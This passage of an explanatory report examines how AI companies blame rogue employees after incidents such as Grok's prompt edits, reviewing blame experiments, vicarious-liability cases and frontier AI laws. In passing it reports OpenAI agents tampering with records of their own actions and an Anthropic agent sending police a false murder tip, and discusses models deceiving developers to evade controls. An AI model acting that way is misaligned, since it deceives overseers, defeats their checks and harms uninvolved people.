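
Some participants had first learned that the retailer gave to charity and supported local sports, while the rest had learned that it was aggressive toward small stores and cared little about its staff. The report ended with one of two company statements. In one, the retailer blamed the buyer alone and said responsibility lay "with the individual, not the institution". In the other, it apologized for his actions and said it was reviewing its policies.

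Readers then rated the company's ethics and their own intention to criticize it to others on seven-point scales. For the retailer with a good record, blaming the buyer worked better than apologizing. Readers rated its ethics 4.17 when it blamed the buyer and 3.68 when it apologized. Their intention to criticize it was 3.34 when it blamed the buyer and 4.12 when it apologized, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). For the retailer with a bad record, the choice of statement made no difference, and the ethics rating was 2.11 either way.

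The retailer's record affected its ethics rating much more than its statement did. Readers who saw the apology rated the retailer about 1.6 points higher on the ethics scale if it had a good record, more than three times the gain from blaming the buyer.

The apology also named the buyer. When readers were asked whether the company was trying to direct blame and attention at him, they gave the apology 5.05 out of 7 and the other statement 6.21. The experiment compared a company that denied any share of responsibility with one that named the same culprit but apologized and promised a review. The apology and review did not help either retailer, and the well-regarded one did worse with them. Perhaps a review suggests that something needs fixing. The researchers did not vary the apology and the review separately, so it is unclear which one readers held against the company.

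The story was also unusually favorable to the retailer. A court had established who the culprit was, and he had acted deliberately, for money, and falsified the company's paperwork. When Babuschkin blamed a new employee for the edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025, outsiders had only Babuschkin's word that the employee had acted alone.

### When readers doubt the company

In *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive* (2019), Antonetti and Baghi reported four experiments in which a company blamed an employee or a supplier. Blame could improve people's view of the company's ethics more than an apology or silence did, but only if a credible third party identified the culprit and the company described the culprit in vivid detail. The researchers made some readers suspicious by first showing them an article about an unrelated company that had fabricated its profits. Readers who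 doubted a company's honesty saw its blaming of others as manipulative.

Detail can make blame persuasive, but it can also expose a company to criticism. Babuschkin gave this kind of detail when he remarked on a former OpenAI employee, and critics attacked him for treating a colleague that way. In May, xAI avoided that criticism by saying nothing about the person, but this probably made its statement less convincing.

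Blaming a supplier may also hurt large companies more than small ones. In another experiment from the 2024 paper, 503 Americans read about an invented chocolate company whose supplier used child labor. When the company was large and readers knew of no charitable record, their willingness to buy from it was 3.01 out of 7 if it blamed the supplier and 4.41 if it apologized. Blaming the supplier worked better than apologizing for small companies and for large ones with a known charitable record. In a further experiment, 203 people read about contaminated apple juice from a company with a good record. Blaming the supplier generally worked better than apologizing, but it had no clear effect on how ethical the company seemed to the readers most worried about food safety.

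A company hires and supervises its employees, so blaming them may be harder than blaming a supplier. If the results do carry over, they are discouraging for large AI companies, because the people who follow AI safety failures most closely are often already worried about AI.

### "A business" or "an employee"

News coverage can have a similar effect even if the company makes no statement. In *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, Jago and Pfeffer (2019) showed 176 community college students five short news items about local violations, presented as real. Some students read that "a business" had committed each violation, while the others read that "an employee working for a business" had. The students could then sign a petition to fine the business.

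Blaming an employee modestly reduced students' support for fining the employer and the size of the fines they suggested. They still supported a fine in 65.9% of cases when the item blamed an employee, compared with 77.5% when it blamed the business. The suggested fines averaged 5.91 instead of 6.88 on a scale where 10 meant $1,000 or more.

The students also rated how unethical each act was, and blaming an employee may have affected these ratings more when the act looked accidental. It made a clear difference for two accidents, lost time cards and a fire caused by a machine left running, but no reliable difference when somebody refused a refund for infested fruit. The evidence of a difference was weak for an item that resembles Anthropic's exposed files, in which customers' names and email addresses appeared online. If the pattern is real, "human error" is a better excuse than an unauthorized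 change, which somebody makes on purpose. But the five items differed in many other ways, and support for fines did not follow the same pattern.

Pfeffer said in a Stanford article by Binns (2020), *We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies*, that, hypothetically, he would advise a company in trouble to identify a few guilty employees. In their paper, however, Jago and Pfeffer warn that their findings give companies a reason to blame individuals instead of fixing the causes of bad behavior. They also consider that the public may be unfair to companies, because participants judged companies more harshly than individuals for identical acts.

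### The culprit's rank

Pfeffer's advice may depend on which employees the company blames. Across three studies in *Managing the aftermath*, Moisio, Capelli and Sabadie (2021) found that blaming someone else made consumers hold a company less responsible for a crisis, and did so more effectively than an apology or denial. But blaming a regular employee or a small partner firm could make people more inclined to speak badly of the company. Blaming the top management of a large firm seemed to help.

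The researchers call the regular employee an "underdog", so one explanation may be that people sympathize with the weaker side. The corrupt buyer was more senior and had taken bribes, so readers had less reason to feel sorry for him. If so, blaming a recent recruit who was trying to help, as Babuschkin described his colleague, is a poor way to persuade people. Blaming someone more senior would be more persuasive, but companies seldom do it, presumably because top managers approve the statements.

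Effron, Kakkar and Cable (2022), in *Consequences of Perceiving Organization Members as a Unified Entity*, ran two experiments and a field survey on how people assign blame when one member of an organization does wrong. People blamed the organization and its leaders more when its members seemed like a single, unified group. They were more likely to conclude that the leaders had failed to prevent the wrongdoing than that the leaders had actively helped.

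Babuschkin said the new employee had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, which in effect meant that the employee was not fully part of the group. Given these results, that was a sensible defense. But a company that advertises a strong common culture will find this defense harder to use, and the unity that makes it look competent in good times will count against it after a lapse.

### Companies that blamed themselves

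Investors may respond differently from shoppers. In 2004 Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens published a study of how companies explained their performance in annual reports. Companies that took responsibility for poor results had higher share prices a year later, according to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. Lee attributed this to organizations seeming more in control when they accept responsibility. Few executives accept it, though, and Tiedens told the magazine CFO that many struggle to consider that they may have contributed to the problem.

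This evidence comes from real companies and their share prices, but it is a correlation. Well-run companies may find it easier to admit mistakes, and their shares may have done better because they were well run. The study also dealt with disappointing business results, and blaming a weak economy for those is different from blaming a colleague.

If Lee is right about control, blaming one employee may reassure a shopper who wants to know whether the company is decent, but it will do less to reassure an investor, or a business deciding whether to rely on an AI model. Investors and business customers have more reason to ask whether the company can prevent the next failure.

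### When a person and a machine both fail

In the Kiro outage and the Tempe crash, a person and an automated system both contributed to the failure. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six coauthors, 2020) tested how people divide the blame in such cases. Participants read about an invented crash in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a backup to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine.

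In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved. Participants blamed the backup heavily, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver made the mistake and the backup failed to correct it, so both were at fault. Humans received about 17 points more blame than machines for these shared mistakes, on a 100-point scale, in the first study of 786 Americans recruited online.

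*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average score for each pairing when both drivers failed. The scores combine ratings of blame and of responsibility for causing the death.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Score for main driver | Score for backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
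| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Humans received blame scores between 73 and 78 whoever their partner was. Machines received 68 or 69 when they shared the driving with another machine, but only 57 or 53 when they shared it with a human. Having a human partner reduced the blame on the machine but added little to the blame on the human, a milder effect than Elish's moral crumple zone implies.

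The protection was also incomplete. In the second study, some participants rated the car and others rated its manufacturer. Even when a human drove an ordinary car alone and failed to swerve, the car or its manufacturer scored 36.

The gap between humans and machines shrank in later studies. It was about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, but only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read stories in this format. The national sample is the best guide to public opinion, so the effect on the general public is probably small. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers fail, but this result supports that worry much less than their first study did.

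The researchers expect to find the same pattern outside driving, though they did not test this. If it extends to coding agents, Amazon could have expected people to blame Kiro somewhat less once they heard that an engineer had also made a mistake. But the human in the car was a user, whereas the engineer worked for Amazon, as Vasquez did for Uber, so shifting blame from Kiro to the engineer still leaves it within the company.

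### From invented companies to xAI

Baghi and Antonetti used invented companies, which have only the history that researchers give them, and they suggest repeating the tests with real ones. Most people who read about Grok already had an opinion of Musk. If a company's record matters as much as it did for the sports retailer, that opinion probably influenced readers more than anything in xAI's statement.

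Short stories also leave readers to guess at missing details. In another experiment, Jago and Pfeffer found that people judged an organization much more harshly than a person for using a foul-smelling pesticide, by about one standard deviation. The gap fell to about a third of that when the story made clear that few people had suffered or that a supplier was to blame. News coverage of a real incident usually has more detail, so it may matter less whether the coverage blames "an employee" or "the company".

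The participants were mostly American, too. Zemba and colleagues (2006) cite earlier research in which East Asians were more likely than North Americans to attribute an event to a group rather than a person. Reactions can also vary within a country. In a field experiment, *Restoring reputation with direct mail* (2001), men and women responded differently to two versions of a hotel chain's letter about two fires. One version focused on who had caused the fires, and the other on how they could have happened.

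The stories about the buyer, the local businesses and the cars each described a single incident, so they provide no direct evidence about a company that gives the same excuse twice. The excuse may work less well the second time. Moisio and colleagues found that blaming someone else makes the cause of a crisis seem less lasting and less within the company's control. A second incident makes both harder to believe.

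The biggest difference from the Grok case is that the experimenters told participants who was responsible. In the sports retailer example, a court had convicted the buyer, so participants had no reason to suspect that the owner had ordered the bribes. The results therefore show how people judge a company once they accept that an employee was responsible, which many people did not accept in Grok's case.

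## Whether the law excuses a company for an employee's unauthorized act

Persuading readers that an employee was to blame could help a company in the experiments, but the same explanation may help the other side in court. Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. A company that blames an employee may therefore still have to pay for what that employee did.

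Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, so the employee must first have committed one, such as libel or breach of privacy. The wrong must also be closely enough connected with the employee's job. Courts have long disagreed about how close the connection must be, especially when the employee broke the employer's rules. No court seems to have applied this test to an employee's unauthorized change to a chatbot's prompt, but a case about hotel supplies and another about a supermarket's payroll are useful guides.

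### The hotel buyer who ignored instructions

Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked companies that sold supplies to hotels to contribute 1% of those sales. The hotels agreed to favor suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who didn't. This agreement was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

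One of the hotels belonged to Western International Hotels. Its manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part in the boycott. The agent confirmed this but admitted threatening to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid. He said he had disobeyed out of "anger and personal pique" toward the supplier's representative. A jury convicted the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (Ninth Circuit, 1972), named after another defendant.

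The judges ruled that a company is generally guilty of an antitrust offense that its agents commit within the scope of their jobs, even if they act against company policy and express instructions. They reasoned that owners press managers to make money, managers pass the pressure down, and employees are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law seriously if obeying it costs the company profits. They also noted that in a large company it is hard to identify the individuals responsible, and that the company keeps the gains. The acquittal of the hotel's manager made no difference to the ruling.

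Part of this reasoning is specific to antitrust law, which mostly does not require proof that anyone meant to break it, but federal courts have applied the same rule to many other crimes. Blaming a junior employee does not help the company either. In *United States v. Armour & Co* (Third Circuit, 1948), a case about salesmen who had violated regulations, the judges quoted an earlier ruling that courts do not distinguish between officers and agents.

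### The auditor with a grudge

The British case had the opposite outcome. In 2013 Morrisons, a supermarket chain, gave a senior auditor named Andrew Skelton the payroll data of about 126,000 employees to send to the accounting firm KPMG. He sent it but also kept a copy. He wanted revenge because Morrisons had given him a warning for minor misconduct that summer. In January 2014 he posted the data of nearly 99,000 colleagues online, using a false email account he had set up to frame one of them. A court later sentenced him to eight years in prison.

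More than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge found that the company had not itself broken the duties they cited, but held it vicariously liable for what Skelton had done. The Court of Appeal agreed. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court reversed the finding of vicarious liability (*WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*).

English law holds an employer liable if the wrongful act was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that it can fairly count as part of the job. Skelton needed the access his job gave him to leak the data, but the judges held that opportunity alone does not make the employer liable. They distinguished an employee who is "engaged, however misguidedly, in furthering his employer's business" from one pursuing a personal vendetta. In 2016 the same court had held Morrisons liable for a gas station attendant's assault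 on a motorist, because the attendant was ordering the man to keep away from the company's premises.

The judges also decided that data protection law does not rule out vicarious liability, as Browne Jacobson's *Vicarious liability for employers* (2020) explains. A company may still have to pay if an employee leaks data while trying to do their job.

Skelton and the hotel buyer both acted in anger, but Skelton was trying to hurt his employer. The buyer was angry at a supplier, and his threat served a boycott that his employer's hotel had joined. The courts also applied different law, since the American case was a criminal prosecution and the British one a claim for damages.

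### A prompt edit meant to help

The edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025 looks much more like misguided work than a vendetta. Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. If the edit had led Grok to libel someone, xAI could hardly have denied that the employee was doing its business. The lack of approval would probably not have saved xAI from liability. The UK Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment to the effect that employees who defy express instructions are a fact of business life, and that it is fairer for the business to bear the loss than for the victim to do so.

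A company's legal excuse is therefore strongest when the employee was a malicious saboteur and weakest when the employee meant well. Similarly, in the experiments, blaming a corrupt senior buyer could work, but blaming a regular employee could backfire.

xAI gave no motive for the edit of May 2025. To use the Morrisons defense, it would have to identify the person and prove a private motive, with evidence like Skelton's untraceable phone and false email account. An unexplained "unauthorized modification" would not be enough. Someone who slanted Grok's answers to please Musk would probably still count as serving the employer, even if Musk had never asked for it.

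Whether the law excuses the company also depends on the employee's job duties. An accountant who found a way into the prompt files would be acting far outside the job, while an engineer who edits prompts every week would be doing an assigned task badly. A company that lets most of its engineers change a prompt and expects quick fixes will struggle to claim, in court or in public, that an unapproved fix had nothing to do with their work.

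In most of the AI cases, though, it is unclear who could sue. Grok's replies about South Africa were offensive, but they did not obviously wrong a particular person in a way that courts recognize. Someone with a claim can avoid the argument about motive by suing the company for its own negligence, such as leaving the prompt unprotected. The case would then depend more on the quality of the company's controls than on the employee's motive.

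The company's public explanation can become evidence in such a case. American courts generally let the other side use a company's own words against it, so a lawyer could quote xAI's admission that somebody had "circumvented" its review. Lawyers mostly can't use the repairs that followed, because federal rules of evidence bar them from citing later safeguards to prove negligence. The rule exists partly so that companies are not afraid to fix things. It would make Amazon's new review requirement harder to use against the company in court, even if people elsewhere see it as a sign of fault.

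### How controls affect charges and fines

In American criminal law, a company cannot defeat a charge just by showing that it had good controls. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Western International could not escape liability by giving general instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". Some lawyers read this to suggest that a company that did enforce its instructions might escape liability, but courts have mostly not accepted that defense.

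Controls matter more before and after the trial. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they look at its compliance program, meaning the rules, training, checks and reporting channels it uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking. Under the Justice Department's manual, it may not be appropriate to charge a company that has a robust program over "the single isolated act of a rogue employee". In its guidance on judging these programs, the department asks prosecutors to consider whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Prosecutors also look at whether the company found and dealt with the root causes of earlier misconduct.

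After a company is convicted, federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines to calculate its culpability score. The score starts at five, and an effective compliance program lowers it by three. Each score corresponds to a range of multipliers for a base fine. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, an effective program reduces the range of possible fines from $10 million to $20 million down to $4 million to $8 million.

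Under the guidelines, a company can get credit for a good program even if the program failed to stop a particular offense. But the company usually loses the credit if senior executives took part or if it waited unreasonably long to report the offense, and judges have hardly ever granted the credit.

A company that blames a rogue employee therefore has to prove a good deal about itself. A written policy that the employee broke is only a start. The company would also want to show that software enforced the policy, that monitoring normally caught violations, and that managers disciplined people who skipped steps, including senior staff. A log full of unapproved edits that nobody had acted on would help the prosecution. So would an earlier incident of the same kind, and by May 2025 xAI would have had trouble calling an unapproved prompt edit isolated. (There is no sign that any of the Grok edits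 was a crime.)

British law gives a company's controls more weight for a few offenses. A company charged with failing to prevent bribery, or a large company charged with failing to prevent fraud, can avoid conviction by proving that it had suitable procedures in place.

### Whether a prompt edit is a reportable incident

Three American states have passed laws specifically for companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois governor signed in July 2026, both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

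Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), one kind of incident occurs when somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission and this leads to "death or bodily injury". xAI's explanation in May 2025 also described an unauthorized modification, but this part of the definition covers only changes to weights that lead to such harm.

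This ground for reporting covers only incidents that involve model weights and cause physical harm. Editing a system prompt does not change the weights, so it is not covered. Even a secret change to the weights would not be reportable on this ground if nobody was hurt.

The other kinds of critical safety incident could include a prompt edit only in extreme cases:

- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee deleted an instruction not to help with biological weapons and a mass poisoning followed, the company would have to report it.
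- **Loss of control of a model.** This also has to cause death or bodily injury.
- **A model that deceives its developer to get around controls.** The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if a test was designed to bring it out. This might describe OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which tampered with records of their own actions, but not a chatbot following the instructions somebody gave it.

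None of Grok's three episodes in 2025 would have qualified. The Kiro outage and Anthropic's source code leak, which involved neither model weights nor injuries, would not have qualified either.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, though New York's lawmakers had originally chosen a broader one. Under an earlier version, as the National Law Review summarized it, developers would also have had to report serious failures of their own controls, including any controls "limiting ability to modify a frontier model". Bypassing prompt review is much closer to that description than to the current definition, although a company could have argued that a prompt is not part of the model. The earlier version also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which a slanted answer about Musk would not provide.

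Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. They gave companies more uniform rules but removed the wording that dealt most directly with change control.

In October 2026 the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's admission that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. It was a response to AI agents acting on their own, so it probably does not cover a rogue employee.

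The European Union's rules leave more room for argument. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, whether a company must report an incident depends on the harm, not on whether someone changed weights or a prompt. Reportable harms include death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

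Most prompt edits would cause none of these. But if an edit made a chatbot abuse an ethnic group, a regulator could argue that the result breached anti-discrimination laws. It is therefore debatable whether the European code covers an episode like Grok's in May 2025, while the three state laws clearly do not cover it.

### What companies must do internally

The state laws also regulate how companies govern themselves, though again mainly for catastrophic risks. In California, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by "internal or external parties", so the legislature considered insiders. It must also describe governance practices that ensure the company follows the framework.

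SB 53 does not require a second person to approve a prompt edit. A company that includes such a rule in its framework must follow it or risk a fine, which gives companies a reason to leave the rule out.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A company that falsely blamed a rogue employee could violate this prohibition, but only if its explanation concerned one of those subjects. An explanation of a chatbot's political answers normally would not concern either. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

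| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Root cause in the report | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
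| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher, under the AI Act |

A report to one of the states needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. A company could supply this without explaining who had access or why an approval step failed. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will see only anonymized summaries. Under the European code, a company must describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. That is much closer to what critics wanted from xAI, although the report goes to regulators.

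The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, does not prevent a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. An employee is a person, so a company could presumably use this clause to blame a single employee. But the clause only preserves the right to make that argument, without making it a defense. The act also leaves duties under other laws in place, including vicarious liability. New York's regulator may require more information after an incident.

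Illinois's audits could do the most to test such an explanation. Under the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs and may have no financial interest in the developer. Its report must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

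An auditor could ask how many people can remove a safeguard from a live model, which xAI, for example, has never disclosed. But the auditor could still ignore edits that affect only a chatbot's politics, because the audit covers compliance with rules about catastrophic risk. It will also take a while to find out how well this works, since the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's bill also included outside audits, but lawmakers removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

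California's whistleblower rules are fairly strong for the people they cover. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and must normally share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

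However, these rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed colleagues skipping prompt review would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The rules also cover only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Reports to outside evaluators are not covered, including those to METR, the organization at the center of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. The law also came too late to protect Devin Kim, whom xAI fired two weeks before the governor signed it.

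### Strict liability

The arguments about motive and controls would matter much less under strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm it causes even if it was not negligent and did not intend the harm. Kahn compares this to owning a tiger, since in many places the owner is responsible if the tiger hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. By October 2026, strict liability was gaining support as a way to make AI companies take safety more seriously.

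Vicarious liability already makes an employer liable without being at fault itself, but the victim must still show that an employee did something wrong. Under strict liability, the victim would not need to show fault by anyone. Blaming one engineer would then be almost useless as a defense against a claim for damages, because it would not matter whether the engineer was careless, well-meaning or vindictive, though lawmakers might make an exception for sabotage. Strict liability would help victims, who can rarely find out how good a company's controls were. It might also make companies franker about what went wrong, since they would have less to gain from arguing over fault.

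Kahn also raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop strangers from altering them, and might stop publishing if it had to pay for any harm those strangers caused. Similarly, a developer that must pay when a hospital misuses its model may prefer to keep control by selling the medical service itself.

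There are good reasons to doubt that strict liability would work. A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and the threat of damages cannot deter a company beyond what it can pay. Victims would still have to prove that the AI system caused their harm. Strict liability would change very little for an episode like Grok's replies about South Africa, where it is hard to identify anyone with a claim. Good controls would no longer help a company defend itself in court, though they would still save it money whenever they prevented an accident.

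Juries may move partly in this direction without a new law. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may regard an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and treat it as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy therefore advises companies to document their risk controls. These records will give a company better evidence if its controls were sound, but they could also show that one employee was able to get around them.
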